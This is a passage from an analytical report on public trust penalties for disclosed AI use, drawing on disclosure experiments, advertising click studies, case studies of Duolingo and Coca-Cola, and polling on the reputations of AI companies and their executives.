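There is little evidence yet that this loss of trust is shrinking. Schilke and Reimann expect disclosures to cause less alarm once AI use becomes routine, but in their experiments, frequent AI users reacted no less strongly than other participants. Repeating such experiments over several years would be a better test, because people can be familiar with a chatbot without believing that careful professionals use one.

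### Disclosing or staying silent

In research by Trusting News, 94% of people wanted journalists to disclose their use of AI. Editor & Publisher's *Most readers want publishers to label AI-generated articles* describes an experiment by Toff and Simon in which readers also wanted disclosure, but had less trust in the outlets that provided it. This gives organisations a reason not to disclose. UVA Darden reports that Business Insider's editor-in-chief told staff in a memo that they could use AI to draft stories, possibly without telling readers.

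If an organisation doesn't disclose that it used AI, somebody else may reveal it. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, trust fell further when a third party exposed the use than when the user disclosed it. As a rough calculation, suppose that disclosure would lower trust in an organisation by 10 points and exposure would lower it by 20. Staying silent would then lose less trust on average only if the chance of exposure were below one half.

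The chance of discovery may be small for one article or advertisement, but it rises with each one published. If each of 20 pieces has a 5% chance of discovery, there is a 64% chance that someone discovers at least one. Many employees also know what their organisation does and could disclose it. For example, the news site Status reported the internal Business Insider memo.

Exposure probably damages trust more than disclosure does because it reveals concealment as well as AI use. In the example with 240 careless and 210 careful AI users, suppose that 80% of the careless ones and 40% of the careful ones hide it. Then 192 careless outlets and 84 careful ones are hiding their AI use, so an exposed outlet has a 70% chance of being careless. Only 48 of the 174 outlets that disclose would be careless, so disclosure should reduce suspicion slightly, from the original 30% to 28%.

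In *The transparency dilemma*, disclosing AI use reduced trust whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Any credit people gave for volunteering the information was therefore too small to cancel the penalty. People may not consider that a less honest organisation would have kept quiet.

Even an organisation that says nothing about AI faces some suspicion, since 47% of people took an uncredited real photograph for AI. Crediting the photographer reduced that share by only four points. An organisation that uses no AI therefore has a reason to say so prominently, though the claim would make it worse if the organisation were later found to have used AI.

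Some outlets disclose their AI use where few people will see it. When Trusting News tested labels that appeared only when readers hovered over an icon, 44% noticed them, compared with over 80% for labels in the sidebar or at the bottom of the article. Trusting News suggests that a label readers have to click on may be a "happy medium". It informs people who look for it and may spare the outlet some of the loss of trust. But readers who discover a hidden label later could see it as concealment, and nobody has yet tested whether they would react as badly as they do when undisclosed AI use is exposed.

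Requiring every organisation to disclose its AI use would remove some of the advantage of silence, but only if someone enforced the rule. Otherwise, honest organisations would suffer the penalty while others avoided it. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, University of Arizona, 2025) suggests using AI detectors to check compliance. But a detector that wrongly flagged human work would expose an innocent organisation to the larger penalty.

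For ordinary organisations, disclosure is usually the safer choice where discovery is likely or where customers would feel deceived. Disclosing minor uses that nobody would ask about is less clearly worthwhile, although 43% of the readers Trusting News surveyed thought it extremely important to disclose even the use of AI for translation. An organisation can also limit AI to tasks where disclosure would reduce trust only slightly, but that would not satisfy the 30% of those readers who thought news organisations should never use AI.

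## How large the penalty is in markets

Whether an organisation should disclose its AI use depends partly on how much business it would lose, which trust ratings alone cannot show.

### The average of 440 results

The meta-analysis *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) averaged 440 results from experiments with 76,142 people. The experiments typically compared reactions to an AI system with reactions to a person doing the same task, in fields such as finance, medicine and entertainment. On average, people reacted slightly worse to AI, with a Cohen's d of −0.21 (95% confidence interval −0.29 to −0.14).

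Suppose one randomly chosen person rates the AI version and another rates the human version. If ratings in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, the chance that the AI version gets the higher rating is

P(AI rated higher) = Φ(d / √2) = Φ(−0.21 / 1.41) ≈ 44%

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. With no aversion to AI, the chance would be 50%.

The effect varies widely around the average. Zehnle and colleagues' prediction interval, the range that should contain the true effect in 95% of new experiments of this kind, runs from about −1.20 to 0.78. In the same random pair, the AI version could score higher anywhere from 20% to 71% of the time. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about a third of them favour AI. The average is therefore a poor guide for a manager trying to predict how customers will react to a particular use of AI.

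In the experiments, the average effect was −0.28 when AI had extensive autonomy but only −0.05 when its autonomy was limited. It was −0.27 when researchers compared AI with a human expert and almost exactly zero when they compared it with a non-expert. People still reacted worse to AI when it performed as well as the human (−0.23), so the aversion isn't just a judgement about quality. The average effect was −0.45 in law and public safety and −0.12 in business operations and management.

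Zehnle and colleagues conclude that effects shrink as experiments become more realistic, but their separate comparisons support this only weakly. The average effect was −0.14 in experiments that measured real behaviour and −0.23 in the rest. It was −0.16 when participants' choices had real consequences for them and −0.22 when they did not. But in field settings the average was −0.25, slightly worse than the −0.21 elsewhere. Any of these differences could be due to chance, and only 21 of the 440 results came from field settings.

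These experiments also measured reactions to the AI more than to the organisation using it. Advertising offers a more direct test, because companies can show different versions of an advertisement to the public and count the clicks.

### Clicks on AI-made advertisements

Hyesoo Lee, a doctoral student at New York University, and three colleagues compared banner advertisements by human experts with AI-modified versions and with advertisements that AI created from scratch. In a field test, people clicked on the fully AI-made advertisements up to 19% more often than on the human ones, according to NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* (2025). The modified versions did no better than the originals. The researchers attribute the success of the fully AI-made advertisements to stronger emotional engagement and images that were easier to take in, according to their abstract in Compass Lexecon's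 *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (2025).

Telling people that the advertisements were made with AI turned a gain in clicks into a loss. In the field test on Google's display network, which places banners on websites and apps, labelled AI advertisements got about 31.5% fewer clicks than unlabelled human ones, according to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*. The effect of the label itself could be even larger. If unlabelled human advertisements got 100 clicks, unlabelled AI ones would get 119 and labelled AI ones 68.5, so adding the label would cut clicks by 42%. This calculation assumes that the 19% gain and the 31.5% loss describe the same advertisements, and the researchers give each figure as a maximum ("up to").

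Other field tests support the finding that AI-made advertisements can do well:

- In a live Instagram campaign for an outdoor-activities company, images from an AI system had an average click rate of 0.98%, compared with 0.65% for a professional designer's, according to INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign*. The system also predicted which images would do well, so the gain did not come from image generation alone.
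- *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) tested advertisements by teams of people and AI, and found no significant overall difference in clicks. Better text raised the click rate by about 1%, too little to produce a clear gain.
- *AI Disguise* analysed more than 16 billion views of display advertisements from over 7,000 advertisers. AI-made images won more clicks than human-made ones, but only if they did not look like AI.

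The last result suggests that suspicion can reduce clicks even without a label. Viewers took intense colours as a sign of AI, and large faces and attractive composition as signs of human work, although these last two were more common in the AI images. According to the Technical University of Munich (TUM), about 59% of the AI advertisements passed as possibly human-made. Images that look artificial may also be worse, and the researchers could not randomly assign how artificial each one looked, so poor quality may explain some of the difference in clicks.

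### Relative and absolute drops

Patil and Rice's *Is that your best effort?* (2026) combined eight studies, some with data from Meta's advertising platforms. According to MediaCat's *AI disclosure*, an AI disclosure reduced click rates by 2.23 percentage points. The effect was larger for handmade products and smaller when the advertisement emphasised the efficiency of machines.

Lee's 31.5% is a relative drop, a share of the clicks an advertisement would otherwise have had, while Patil and Rice's 2.23 is an absolute drop, to be subtracted from the original click rate. The two can't be compared directly, so the table applies each to the same starting rates.

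| Click rate without disclosure | After a relative drop of 31.5% | After an absolute drop of 2.23 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65% | 0.45% | Impossible |
| 3% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| 7.1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 20% | 13.7% | 17.8% |

The two drops are equal if the starting click rate is about 7%. Below that rate, Patil and Rice's drop of 2.23 percentage points is the larger one, even though its number looks smaller. Ordinary display advertisements have much lower click rates. The 16 billion views in *AI Disguise* produced 116 million clicks, or about 0.7%, and a rate of 0.7% cannot fall by 2.23 points. Patil and Rice's figure must therefore come from settings where people clicked far more often, perhaps because they were taking part in an experiment. The figure shows that disclosure reduced clicks, but the proportional reduction can't be calculated without the starting rate.

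Even a large relative drop in clicks involves a small share of viewers. An advertisement with a million views and a click rate of 0.65% gets 6,500 clicks. A 31.5% drop would mean about 2,050 fewer, which matters to the advertiser, but more than 99% of viewers would not have clicked in either case. A missing click also doesn't show that the viewer thinks less of the company.

### A study that found no penalty

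The research company MediaScience showed 900 Americans video advertisements with either one of four AI labels or no label. It found that the labels caused no significant fall in brand choice, brand attitude or liking for the advertisement, according to EMARKETER's *AI in ads isn’t the problem for most consumers*.

Many viewers missed or ignored the label. ContentGrip's *AI disclosure labels show no downside in ad metrics, MediaScience study finds* reports that 36% of viewers thought AI had made the advertisement when it had no label, 38% when it had an icon, and 49% when it had text on screen throughout. The most effective label therefore changed the beliefs of about 13 viewers in 100. As in the newsletter experiment by Adena and colleagues, even a real penalty among so few people would barely change the average.

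The study was too small to detect such a change. With five groups of about 180 people, a difference of up to ten points could be due to chance. Brand attitude was positive among 51% of people who saw no label, 49% of those who saw continuous text and 44% of those who saw the icon. These figures are consistent with either no penalty or a moderate one. According to TV Technology's *Study*, MediaScience developed MediaPET.ai, an AI video platform that was involved in the study, so it also has a commercial interest in the result.

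The null result and Lee's large drop can both be right, because MediaScience measured attitudes to brands after people had watched a whole video, while Lee measured a quick decision about a banner. A label may also reduce clicks just by distracting people. *The Cost of Transparency* (Kerim, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) found that AI labels drew viewers' attention early and away from the persuasive parts of an advertisement. To separate distraction from dislike of AI, researchers would need to show the comparison group an equally visible label about something else.

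The wording of a label probably also matters. Kerim and colleagues found that attitudes worsened more when the label implied more automation. MediaCat reported interviews in which people aged 18 to 30 called "fully AI-generated" advertisements cheap and lazy, and trusted those made with "AI assistance and human supervision" more. *More Than Saying “It's AI”* (Le, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that people liked an advertisement more when they thought it explained AI's role clearly. An advertiser that must use a label may therefore lose less by describing what people did, if the description is true.

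Together, the field tests suggest that AI-made advertisements can perform at least as well as human ones when people do not recognise them as AI-made, and that labels reduce clicks when people notice them. The size of this reduction is much less certain, because the only clear proportional estimate comes from one research team.

### An experiment with car buyers

In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues tracked customers through to purchase. For nine months, they randomly varied what 152,634 users of an Asian car-buying website saw on its product pages. One group saw no summary of other customers' reviews. The other six saw a summary that covered either a car's strengths and weaknesses or only its strengths, and carried one of two labels or none. Each group had roughly 22,000 users, and the average car cost about $62,000.

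| Label on the summary | Appointments, strengths and weaknesses | Purchases, strengths and weaknesses | Appointments, strengths only | Purchases, strengths only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,752 | 70 | 1,934 | 85 |
| "Human Editor-Generated" | 1,709 | 97 | 1,905 | 110 |
| "AI-Generated" | 2,164 | 38 | 1,768 | 87 |

When the summary included weaknesses, the AI label increased requests for a dealer appointment by about a quarter but cut purchases by nearly half. When the summary listed only strengths, the label made almost no difference to purchases. A general aversion to AI should have reduced purchases in both cases.

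Choi and colleagues think customers found the summary more credible because they believed AI had read a large number of reviews. The strengths it listed then persuaded more people to see a dealer, but the weaknesses put them off when they had to commit their money. Both effects were stronger for cars with more reviews, which supports this explanation. If they are right, the website lost sales because customers trusted the AI, which is the opposite of a trust penalty.

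The experiment recorded only 547 purchases across all seven groups. The gap between 38 and 70 is larger than chance would usually produce, but an unusual result is more likely when researchers compare several groups. The experiment is a reason not to treat every fall in sales after an AI disclosure as evidence of hostility to AI.

### Duolingo after the "AI-first" memo

Duolingo, a language-learning app, is the best-documented case of a backlash against an ordinary company. In April 2025 its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, published a letter to staff that promised to make the company "AI-first". Duolingo would stop using contractors for work that AI could do, and teams could hire only if they could not automate more of their work. People on social media threatened a boycott. Ivanova (2025) reported in *Duolingo CEO walks back AI-first comments* that von Ahn retreated in May, writing that he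 did not see AI as replacing what employees do.

That August, von Ahn told investors that user growth was at the low end of expectations because of what he had said about AI, and that the damage was mainly among younger people in the United States and Canada, according to CX Dive (2025). Executives rarely blame their own words, which makes his explanation somewhat more credible. The user numbers are less clear. The table combines figures from CX Dive, Duolingo (2025), Duolingo's *Form 8-K* (2026), Pulse 2.0's *Duolingo* (2026) and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo Q3 2026* (2026). User numbers for the second quarters of 2024 and 2025 are calculated from the growth rates.

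| Selected quarters | Daily users | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2024 | About 34 million | 60% |
| January–March 2025 | 46.6 million | 49% |
| April–June 2025 (the memo) | About 47.7 million | 40% |
| July–September 2025 | Over 50 million | 36% |
| January–March 2026 | 56.5 million | 21% |
| April–June 2026 | 58.7 million | 23% |
| July–September 2026 | 64.9 million | 29% |

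Duolingo's growth in daily users was slowing before the memo. It had fallen from 60% to 49% by early 2025, even though a popular marketing campaign in which the app's owl mascot "died" helped growth that quarter. If growth had stayed at 49% in the quarter of the memo, Duolingo would have had about 50.8 million daily users, 3 million more than it did. If the memo caused that entire gap, the loss was about 6% of users, but the earlier slowdown and the end of the campaign probably caused some of it.

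Duolingo kept gaining users after the backlash, so more people joined or returned than left in protest. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was 41% higher than a year earlier. However, revenue is slow to reflect changes in subscription sales, because Duolingo spreads each payment over the period it covers.

The deeper slowdown in early 2026 has other possible causes. Von Ahn said that more advertisements and prompts to subscribe may have put users off, according to Invezz's *Duolingo stock sinks* (2026). Duolingo also stopped publishing its edgier social media posts after the backlash, which may have reduced its publicity. The share price is an even worse measure of reputation. It fell by 14% after the company's first-quarter results for 2026, which The Next Web (2026) attributes to the risk that AI will make language lessons a cheap commodity. Those investors were worried about competition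 from AI, not about customers who dislike it.

Growth then recovered while Duolingo was using AI more than ever. The company published 20,500 course units in the first quarter of 2026, up from 7,100 per quarter in 2025 and 1,800 in 2024, largely thanks to AI. A campaign to win back lapsed users helped the recovery, as did comparison with the weak months after the memo. Even so, if customers mainly objected to AI-made lessons, they should have objected more as the number of lessons grew. They seem to have reacted to the announcement, especially what it said about workers. Stephanie Liu, an analyst at the research company Forrester, told CX Dive that the letter explained how AI would save the company money but not how it would help anyone learn a language.

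### Coca-Cola's Christmas advertisements

Coca-Cola used AI to remake its well-known "Holidays Are Coming" advertisement in 2024 and again in 2025. Artists and people in the advertising industry were scathing. MediaPost reports that one popular comment called the 2024 version "the most soulless commercial possible", and that Coca-Cola hid comments on the page.

Viewers in advertising tests liked Coca-Cola's AI-generated Christmas advertisement. System1, which measures emotional responses to advertisements, gave the 2024 version 5.9 out of 6, and viewers most often said they felt excited or uplifted. The 2025 version also scored 5.9, according to System1's *AI or No AI, Coke Gets the Christmas Love* (2025). *Silver Santa*, from the testing company iSpot, reports a very positive response to another of the 2024 advertisements.

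System1 did not tell viewers of the 2024 version that AI had made it. The score therefore shows that the public did not find the images repellent, but it does not measure how people would have reacted if they had known. Viewers also already associated the advertisement's lorries and music with Christmas, an advantage that a new advertisement would lack. A better test would be to tell a random half of viewers about the AI and compare the two groups' opinions of Coca-Cola a few weeks later.

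Forrester's *Coca-Cola’s AI-Generated Holiday Ads Approach A Creative Tipping Point* points out that the AI advertisements ran alongside a conventional commercial, a truck tour and promotions on packaging, so nobody could attribute a change in sales to the AI. The evidence suggests that the backlash was much stronger among people who make advertisements than among people who watch them. But Coca-Cola is an unusually familiar brand, and a small company without an established reputation might suffer more.

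Some uses of AI please customers. People enjoyed Coca-Cola's 2023 *Create Real Magic* platform but mocked its 2025 Christmas commercial, according to the University of Mississippi's *Ole Miss Study Explores Why Some AI Ads Fail While Others Succeed* (2026). The researchers advise companies to use AI where it suits the ad's purpose and theme. *Create Real Magic* invited people to make pictures with AI, whereas the commercial used AI in a tradition that people associate with warmth and nostalgia.

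### Layoffs blamed on AI

There is much less market evidence about employers that blame layoffs on AI. Duolingo is the closest case, since its memo linked AI to contractors losing work, but the company did not announce mass redundancies.

Sales figures after layoffs are hard to interpret because companies often cut staff when business is already poor, and customers may get worse service afterwards. Sales could therefore fall for reasons unrelated to anyone's opinion of AI. Employers also have a motive to mention AI, because investors may like hearing about efficiency more than weak demand. Researchers could test the effect by describing the same layoffs to two groups, blaming AI in one version and falling orders in the other, and then offering participants a real choice between the company's product and a rival's. Claims about how much blaming layoffs on AI hurts a brand will be mostly guesswork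 until someone runs such an experiment.

### Brands that promise "no AI"

Some companies try to profit from hostility to AI by promising not to use it. The soap brand Dove promised in 2024 never to use AI in place of real women in its advertisements, and the clothing brand Aerie made a similar promise in 2025 about AI-generated people. Both had already built their marketing on unretouched bodies, so the promises suited their existing customers, and it would be difficult to tell how much of any gain in sales came from the promises rather than the rest of the marketing.

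The car-buying experiment offers better evidence, although its label referred to a human editor and did not mention AI. Across the two kinds of summary, those labelled "Human Editor-Generated" were followed by 207 purchases, compared with 155 for the same summaries without a label. The increase of about a third is larger than chance would usually produce. But in the Trusting News experiment, a "no AI" label seems to have added little, as readers were also highly confident without any label.

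A "no AI" promise is probably worth most where customers are paying for human effort. Patil and Rice found a larger penalty for handmade goods, which is consistent with this. A potter or an illustrator could gain from such a promise, while a parcel company would have little reason to make one. Its value also depends on competitors, because the promise stops distinguishing a brand once every brand makes it.

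A promise not to use AI is hard to keep, because a company that rules out AI images may still use AI to choose who sees an advertisement or to answer customers' emails. Dove and Aerie limited their promises to images of people, and a promise that narrow is easier to check than a claim to use no AI anywhere.

### Why aversion could shrink while opinion worsened

American opinion of AI became much more negative between 2022 and 2023 and has stayed that way. But Zehnle and colleagues found that aversion in experiments was shrinking. The table shows their average effects by publication year, for all reactions and for three types.

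| Published | All reactions | Judgements, such as competence | Feelings | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | −0.33 | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.71 |
| 2010–2014 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.72 | No figure |
| 2015–2019 | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
| 2020–2023 | −0.12 | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

In the latest period, people judged AI about as favourably as humans, but they still felt slightly worse about it and were slightly less willing to use it or follow its advice. *From Tools to Agents*, a meta-analysis of 287 results from more than 119,000 people, also found that reluctance to accept AI was small and decreasing.

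The dates of the studies explain part of the conflict with the polls. *Not all AI is created equal*, an article from Valenzuela's business school, Esade, says resistance has fallen especially since 2022. But the latest studies in the meta-analysis date from 2023, and academics often publish an experiment a year or more after running it. So most of the data must come from before the sharp rise in public concern, and can't show whether aversion kept falling afterwards.

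The experiments and polls also measure different things. An experiment might test whether a person would follow an AI system's investment advice, while a poll measures whether people think AI is good for society. As AI improves, someone can reasonably trust its advice more and worry more about jobs. The near-zero figure for judgements of competence fits this explanation well, because many of the public's complaints, such as lost work and weaker human relationships, do not depend on AI performing badly.

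The average effect may also have shrunk because researchers changed what they studied. The meta-analysis compares different experiments from different years rather than repeats of the same experiment. Robots produced an average effect of −0.83, so if recent studies tested robots less often and familiar software more often, the overall average would have shrunk even if nobody had changed their mind.

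Newer disclosure studies give no sign that the penalty has disappeared. Lee and colleagues reported their 31.5% drop in 2025, and Patil and Rice published theirs in 2026. Both studies concern creative work, where people value effort, so they may reflect an objection that better AI would not remove. Advertising platforms, many of which now require AI labels, could measure the trend directly by withholding the label from a small random share of viewers each year. How the difference in clicks changed from year to year would show whether customers were getting used to AI or turning further against it.

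## The standing of companies that build or promote AI

If dislike of AI harms any business's reputation, it should harm AI developers' most, because companies such as OpenAI sell little else. A bank, by contrast, can drop its chatbot if customers complain.

In both 2024 and 2026, 59% of Americans told Pew Research Center that they had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Gottfried and colleagues report that the total stayed level because distrust rose among Democrats and fell among Republicans. But when Gallup asked about businesses of every kind, the share with at least some trust in them to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026. Among adults under 30, that share fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

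Gallup also found a fall among Republicans, from 41% to 35%. This seems to contradict Pew, but Pew's comparison starts in 2024 and Gallup's in 2025. Republicans may have come to view AI companies more favourably after Donald Trump's election and slightly less so since, or they may think better of developers than of business in general.

Low trust in AI companies looks less unusual beside trust in other institutions. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives results from a May survey of 1,048 adults by the polling company Morning Consult, which asked who could be trusted to use AI responsibly. Each score is the share who answered "can" minus the share who answered "cannot". AI companies scored −14, large technology companies −18, news organisations −22 and the federal government −28. Banks (−7) and hospitals (−1) did better, but only respondents themselves, their families and their friends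 had positive scores. AI companies scored +11 among people earning $100,000 or more, but −22 among those earning under $50,000.

### How well people know the companies

Many Americans have never heard of the companies that dominate news about AI. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) surveyed 2,187 registered voters in March about which firms they had heard of. Recognition was 96% each for Google and Amazon, and at least 92% for Microsoft, Apple and Meta. It was 74% for OpenAI, 54% for the chip maker Nvidia, 47% for Anthropic (which makes the chatbot Claude) and 15% for Elon Musk's xAI. Only 1.8% claimed to know an invented company called Moros, so not many people were ticking names at random.

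Some products are much better known than their makers. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) found that 90% of respondents had heard of ChatGPT and 51% had heard of Grok, xAI's chatbot. The survey listed Musk's name beside Grok, which may have helped people recognise it.

People can have heard of a company without having an opinion of it. The table shows Laughlin's figures for how many Americans trusted each AI brand to "do the right thing" in March and April 2026. The last column is calculated from the others and leaves out people with no opinion.

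| Brand | Trust | Distrust | No opinion | Distrust among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | 38% | 15% | 47% | 28% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 37% | 16% | 47% | 30% |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | 35% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | 42% |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | 44% |
| xAI | about 9% | 11% | 80% | about 55% |

Nearly three-quarters of Americans had no opinion of Anthropic, so its ratings reflect the views of only a minority of the public. More people trusted than distrusted every brand here except xAI, even though AI companies as a group scored −14. The two questions differ, but people also seem to judge "AI companies" more harshly than most of the names they recognise. In the United States, trust exceeded distrust by 18 points for ChatGPT and by nine points for OpenAI, the company that makes it.

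Over the year to April 2026, this margin of trust over distrust fell by 5.5 points for xAI, 5 for Meta AI and 2.2 for OpenAI. It rose by 1.4 for Anthropic and 6 for Gemini.

### What a reputation ranking measures

The best-known American ranking of corporate reputations is the Axios Harris Poll 100, produced by the news site Axios and the polling company Harris. In May 2026 it placed Nvidia fourth, behind Chewy (a pet-supplies retailer), Toyota and Samsung (The Harris Poll, *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings*, 2026). Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th (Axios, 2026). Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had very good scores, while Meta and Musk's social network, X, did much worse (Sherwood News).

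Harris's method explains some of the difference between these ranks and the low trust in AI companies that other polls find. Harris first asked people to name companies with good or bad reputations, and ranked only the 100 named most often. People then rated companies they said they knew very well or somewhat well, and each company received about 325 ratings (Axios, 2026).

Anthropic's rank therefore comes from the minority of Americans who know it, and they are not representative of Americans overall. Alvarez and colleagues found that Democrats were 20 percentage points more likely than Republicans to have heard of Anthropic, and people with postgraduate degrees were 26 points more likely than those with no more than a high school education. Harris weights its results to match the adult population, but this cannot show what people who have never heard of Anthropic would think of it if they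 had. Anthropic could lose its high rank as it becomes better known, even if nobody who knows it now changes their mind.

### Dislike of AI, older distrust and conduct

A poor reputation could come from dislike of AI, from distrust of technology companies that began before chatbots, or from something a particular company did. Dislike of AI is not the whole explanation, because AI companies' reputations differ and those most closely tied to AI do not have the worst. Nvidia, which sells the chips that most AI runs on, ranks fourth for reputation. Yet in an NBC poll reported by Fortune (2026), registered voters rated AI itself lower than Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency carrying out Trump's deportations, which 56% viewed negatively and 38% favourably.

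Dislike of AI probably lowers the whole industry's ratings. Morning Consult tracks over 3,000 brands in 198 categories, and AI has the tenth-highest average distrust among people who know the brands, just above social media. Six in ten AI brands are in the most distrusted quarter of all brands, and only one, the image generator Adobe Firefly, is in the less distrusted half. These brands belong to old and new companies with very different histories, so their shared association with AI is the most likely cause of the distrust.

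Older distrust explains much of the difference in reputation between companies. When X was still called Twitter, Meta came 97th and Twitter 98th in a Harris ranking (Tech Newsday, *Tech titans dominate Axios Harris rankings*). In 2024 Meta scored 59.6 and X 58.8, compared with 71.8 for OpenAI and 81.2 for Nvidia, which came first (Axios, *X vs. Nvidia*, 2024). Americans also trusted social media companies less on AI than they trusted Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI (Axios, *Americans don't trust social media companies with AI*, 2024). In 2026 Meta still has a poor reputation, and a larger share of Americans distrust its AI brand than any other.

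People distrust some big tech companies more than others, however. Google and Microsoft are as big as Meta, but their AI brands are the least distrusted in the table among people with an opinion. People seem to extend their opinion of a parent company, good or bad, to its AI.

The best evidence on how a company's conduct affects its standing comes from a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in February 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to give the military broader access to Claude or lose a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and lost the contract. OpenAI then signed its own deal. The two companies sell similar products, so general dislike of AI cannot explain any difference in how people react to them.

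In March, Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) found that nearly half of registered voters sided with Anthropic over Hegseth. But ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 56% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the dispute. Among those who had heard of it, 50% said punishing the company was government overreach and 35% said it was necessary for national security. In May, Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) similarly found that most people knew too little to tell AI companies apart but reacted strongly when told about specific conduct, such as Anthropic's refusal.

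The dispute may not explain Anthropic's 15th place, because many people had probably given their ratings before the news broke. Harris collected the ratings between 13 February and 3 March, and Anthropic lost the contract on 27 February.

Party loyalty has also become a separate influence on companies' reputations. In 2024 OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and by 2026 the gap was 12 points. OpenAI ranked 68th overall in both years despite this large change in who likes it. The Harris Poll found the same shift towards Republicans in the reputations of technology companies generally. Anthropic is an exception, with a gap of one point.

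Nobody seems to have measured all these influences in the same group of people, so their relative sizes are unknown. The evidence is consistent with a general loss of standing for companies involved in AI, large differences between companies that predate that involvement, and a smaller effect of recent conduct, limited to people who follow the news.

### Data centres

People who distrust an AI company can usually do little about it, but opponents of a data centre have more power because the builder often needs permission from a local council and electricity from a regulated utility. ABC News reports that in October about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new data centres in the country, and even more opposed one in their own community. An Annenberg poll cited by Common Dreams (2026) also found that more than 60% of respondents opposed AI facilities in their area.

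This opposition has already stopped some projects. Residents in Arizona had blocked several large ones by February 2026, according to *A Populist Backlash Over AI is Brewing in America* (Lissner, 2026). In Tucson, the city council voted unanimously in August 2025 against annexing land for a complex known as Project Blue. The vote delayed the developer and led it to pursue the site without the city and switch to a cooling system that uses less water. Opposition has also affected who regulates power companies. Lissner reports that concern about electricity bills helped Democrats in Georgia win their first seats on the state's utility commission since 2007.

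Companies have responded mainly to complaints about costs. Politicians in both parties, including Trump, called on technology companies to pay their "fair share" of utility bills. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay rates high enough to cover the electricity its data centres use, and not to ask for local property-tax reductions. Those promises address two common complaints, but not the noise or how few permanent jobs a data centre creates, both of which Lissner heard about in meetings with more than 300 Americans.

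The effect of opposition on the industry as a whole is harder to estimate. A company that loses one site may still build its data centre at another, losing months and some money. Shortages of equipment or grid connections also delay projects, so a count of delayed projects would exaggerate the effect of residents' opposition. National restrictions have made less progress than local ones. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a pause on construction but failed to win over other progressives.

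The cost also has little to do with a company's standing with its customers. A well-liked developer needs as much electricity as a disliked one, and residents who object to their bills or the noise have no reason to care which chatbot the data centre serves. Some of them do want to slow AI down. In an August poll by CNBC and the research firm Generation Lab, 60% of Americans aged 18 to 34 said data centre construction should slow (Wilkins, 2026, *Young People Hate AI CEOs*).

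### Executives and their warnings

The leaders of AI companies have worse ratings than most of the companies. Johnson (2026), a pollster, writes in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* that most voters do not trust these leaders to make decisions in society's best interests. CNBC asked its young respondents which of nine executives they trusted to act responsibly on AI, and most distrusted all nine. Satya Nadella of Microsoft did best, with 35% trusting him. Alex Karp of the data company Palantir did worst, with 81% distrusting him, compared with 71% for Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, 70% for Musk and 69% for Sam Altman of OpenAI.

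Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned about the dangers of AI more prominently than most of his rivals. More than three in four young adults distrusted him, according to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026). His warnings do not appear to have made him more trusted than Altman or Zuckerberg.

But the CNBC poll seems to have given respondents no way to say they didn't know an executive. TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026) reports that 31% trusted Altman, which with the 69% who distrusted him makes 100%. Only about half of voters have even heard of Anthropic, so many young people must have been rating someone they didn't know. A poll for the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against big technology companies, did allow people to give no opinion. In that poll, 49% viewed Zuckerberg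 unfavourably, 34% viewed him favourably, and 18% had no opinion. The CNBC format would hurt a less well-known executive's ratings far more than Zuckerberg's.

Anthropic's high rank is weak evidence that warning about AI helps a company's reputation. Its leader is outspoken about the risks, but Altman has also warned about AI, and OpenAI ranks much lower. The companies also differ in their products, their size and their dealings with the government, any of which could matter more than what their leaders say.

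Axios says executives' predictions of job losses are "fueling Americans' apprehension", but cites no test of this. The claim is plausible, but it concerns fear of AI more than trust in the companies. A warning that frightens people could still make the speaker seem honest, or it could make them seem reckless for building something so dangerous or boastful about the product's power.

Several years of public warnings about AI have given the industry little reputation for candour. Morning Consult's survey comes closest to measuring how people respond to these warnings. Given a list of statements about US AI companies, 13% of respondents agreed that the companies were upfront about the limitations and risks of their products, 33% that they dismissed or downplayed legitimate concerns, and 13% that they sincerely wanted to limit the harm their products might do. Agreement was low for every statement,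 so these figures do not mean that everyone else disagreed.

Companies' actions on AI risks may affect their standing more than their warnings do. JUST Capital, a non-profit that rates corporate conduct, suggests that companies could win more support by explaining the limits they place on AI. It found that two of six hyperscalers, the largest operators of data centres, publish a dedicated report on AI transparency, and that 37% of 110 companies publish principles for responsible AI. Anthropic set such a limit when it refused the Pentagon's terms. It lost a contract as a result, and the people who heard about the refusal mostly approved. This gives some reason to think that a decision that sacrifices business persuades people more than a warning does. To test this, researchers would have to show people the warning with and without the decision, then ask them about both the company and AI.

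### Boycotts and growing use

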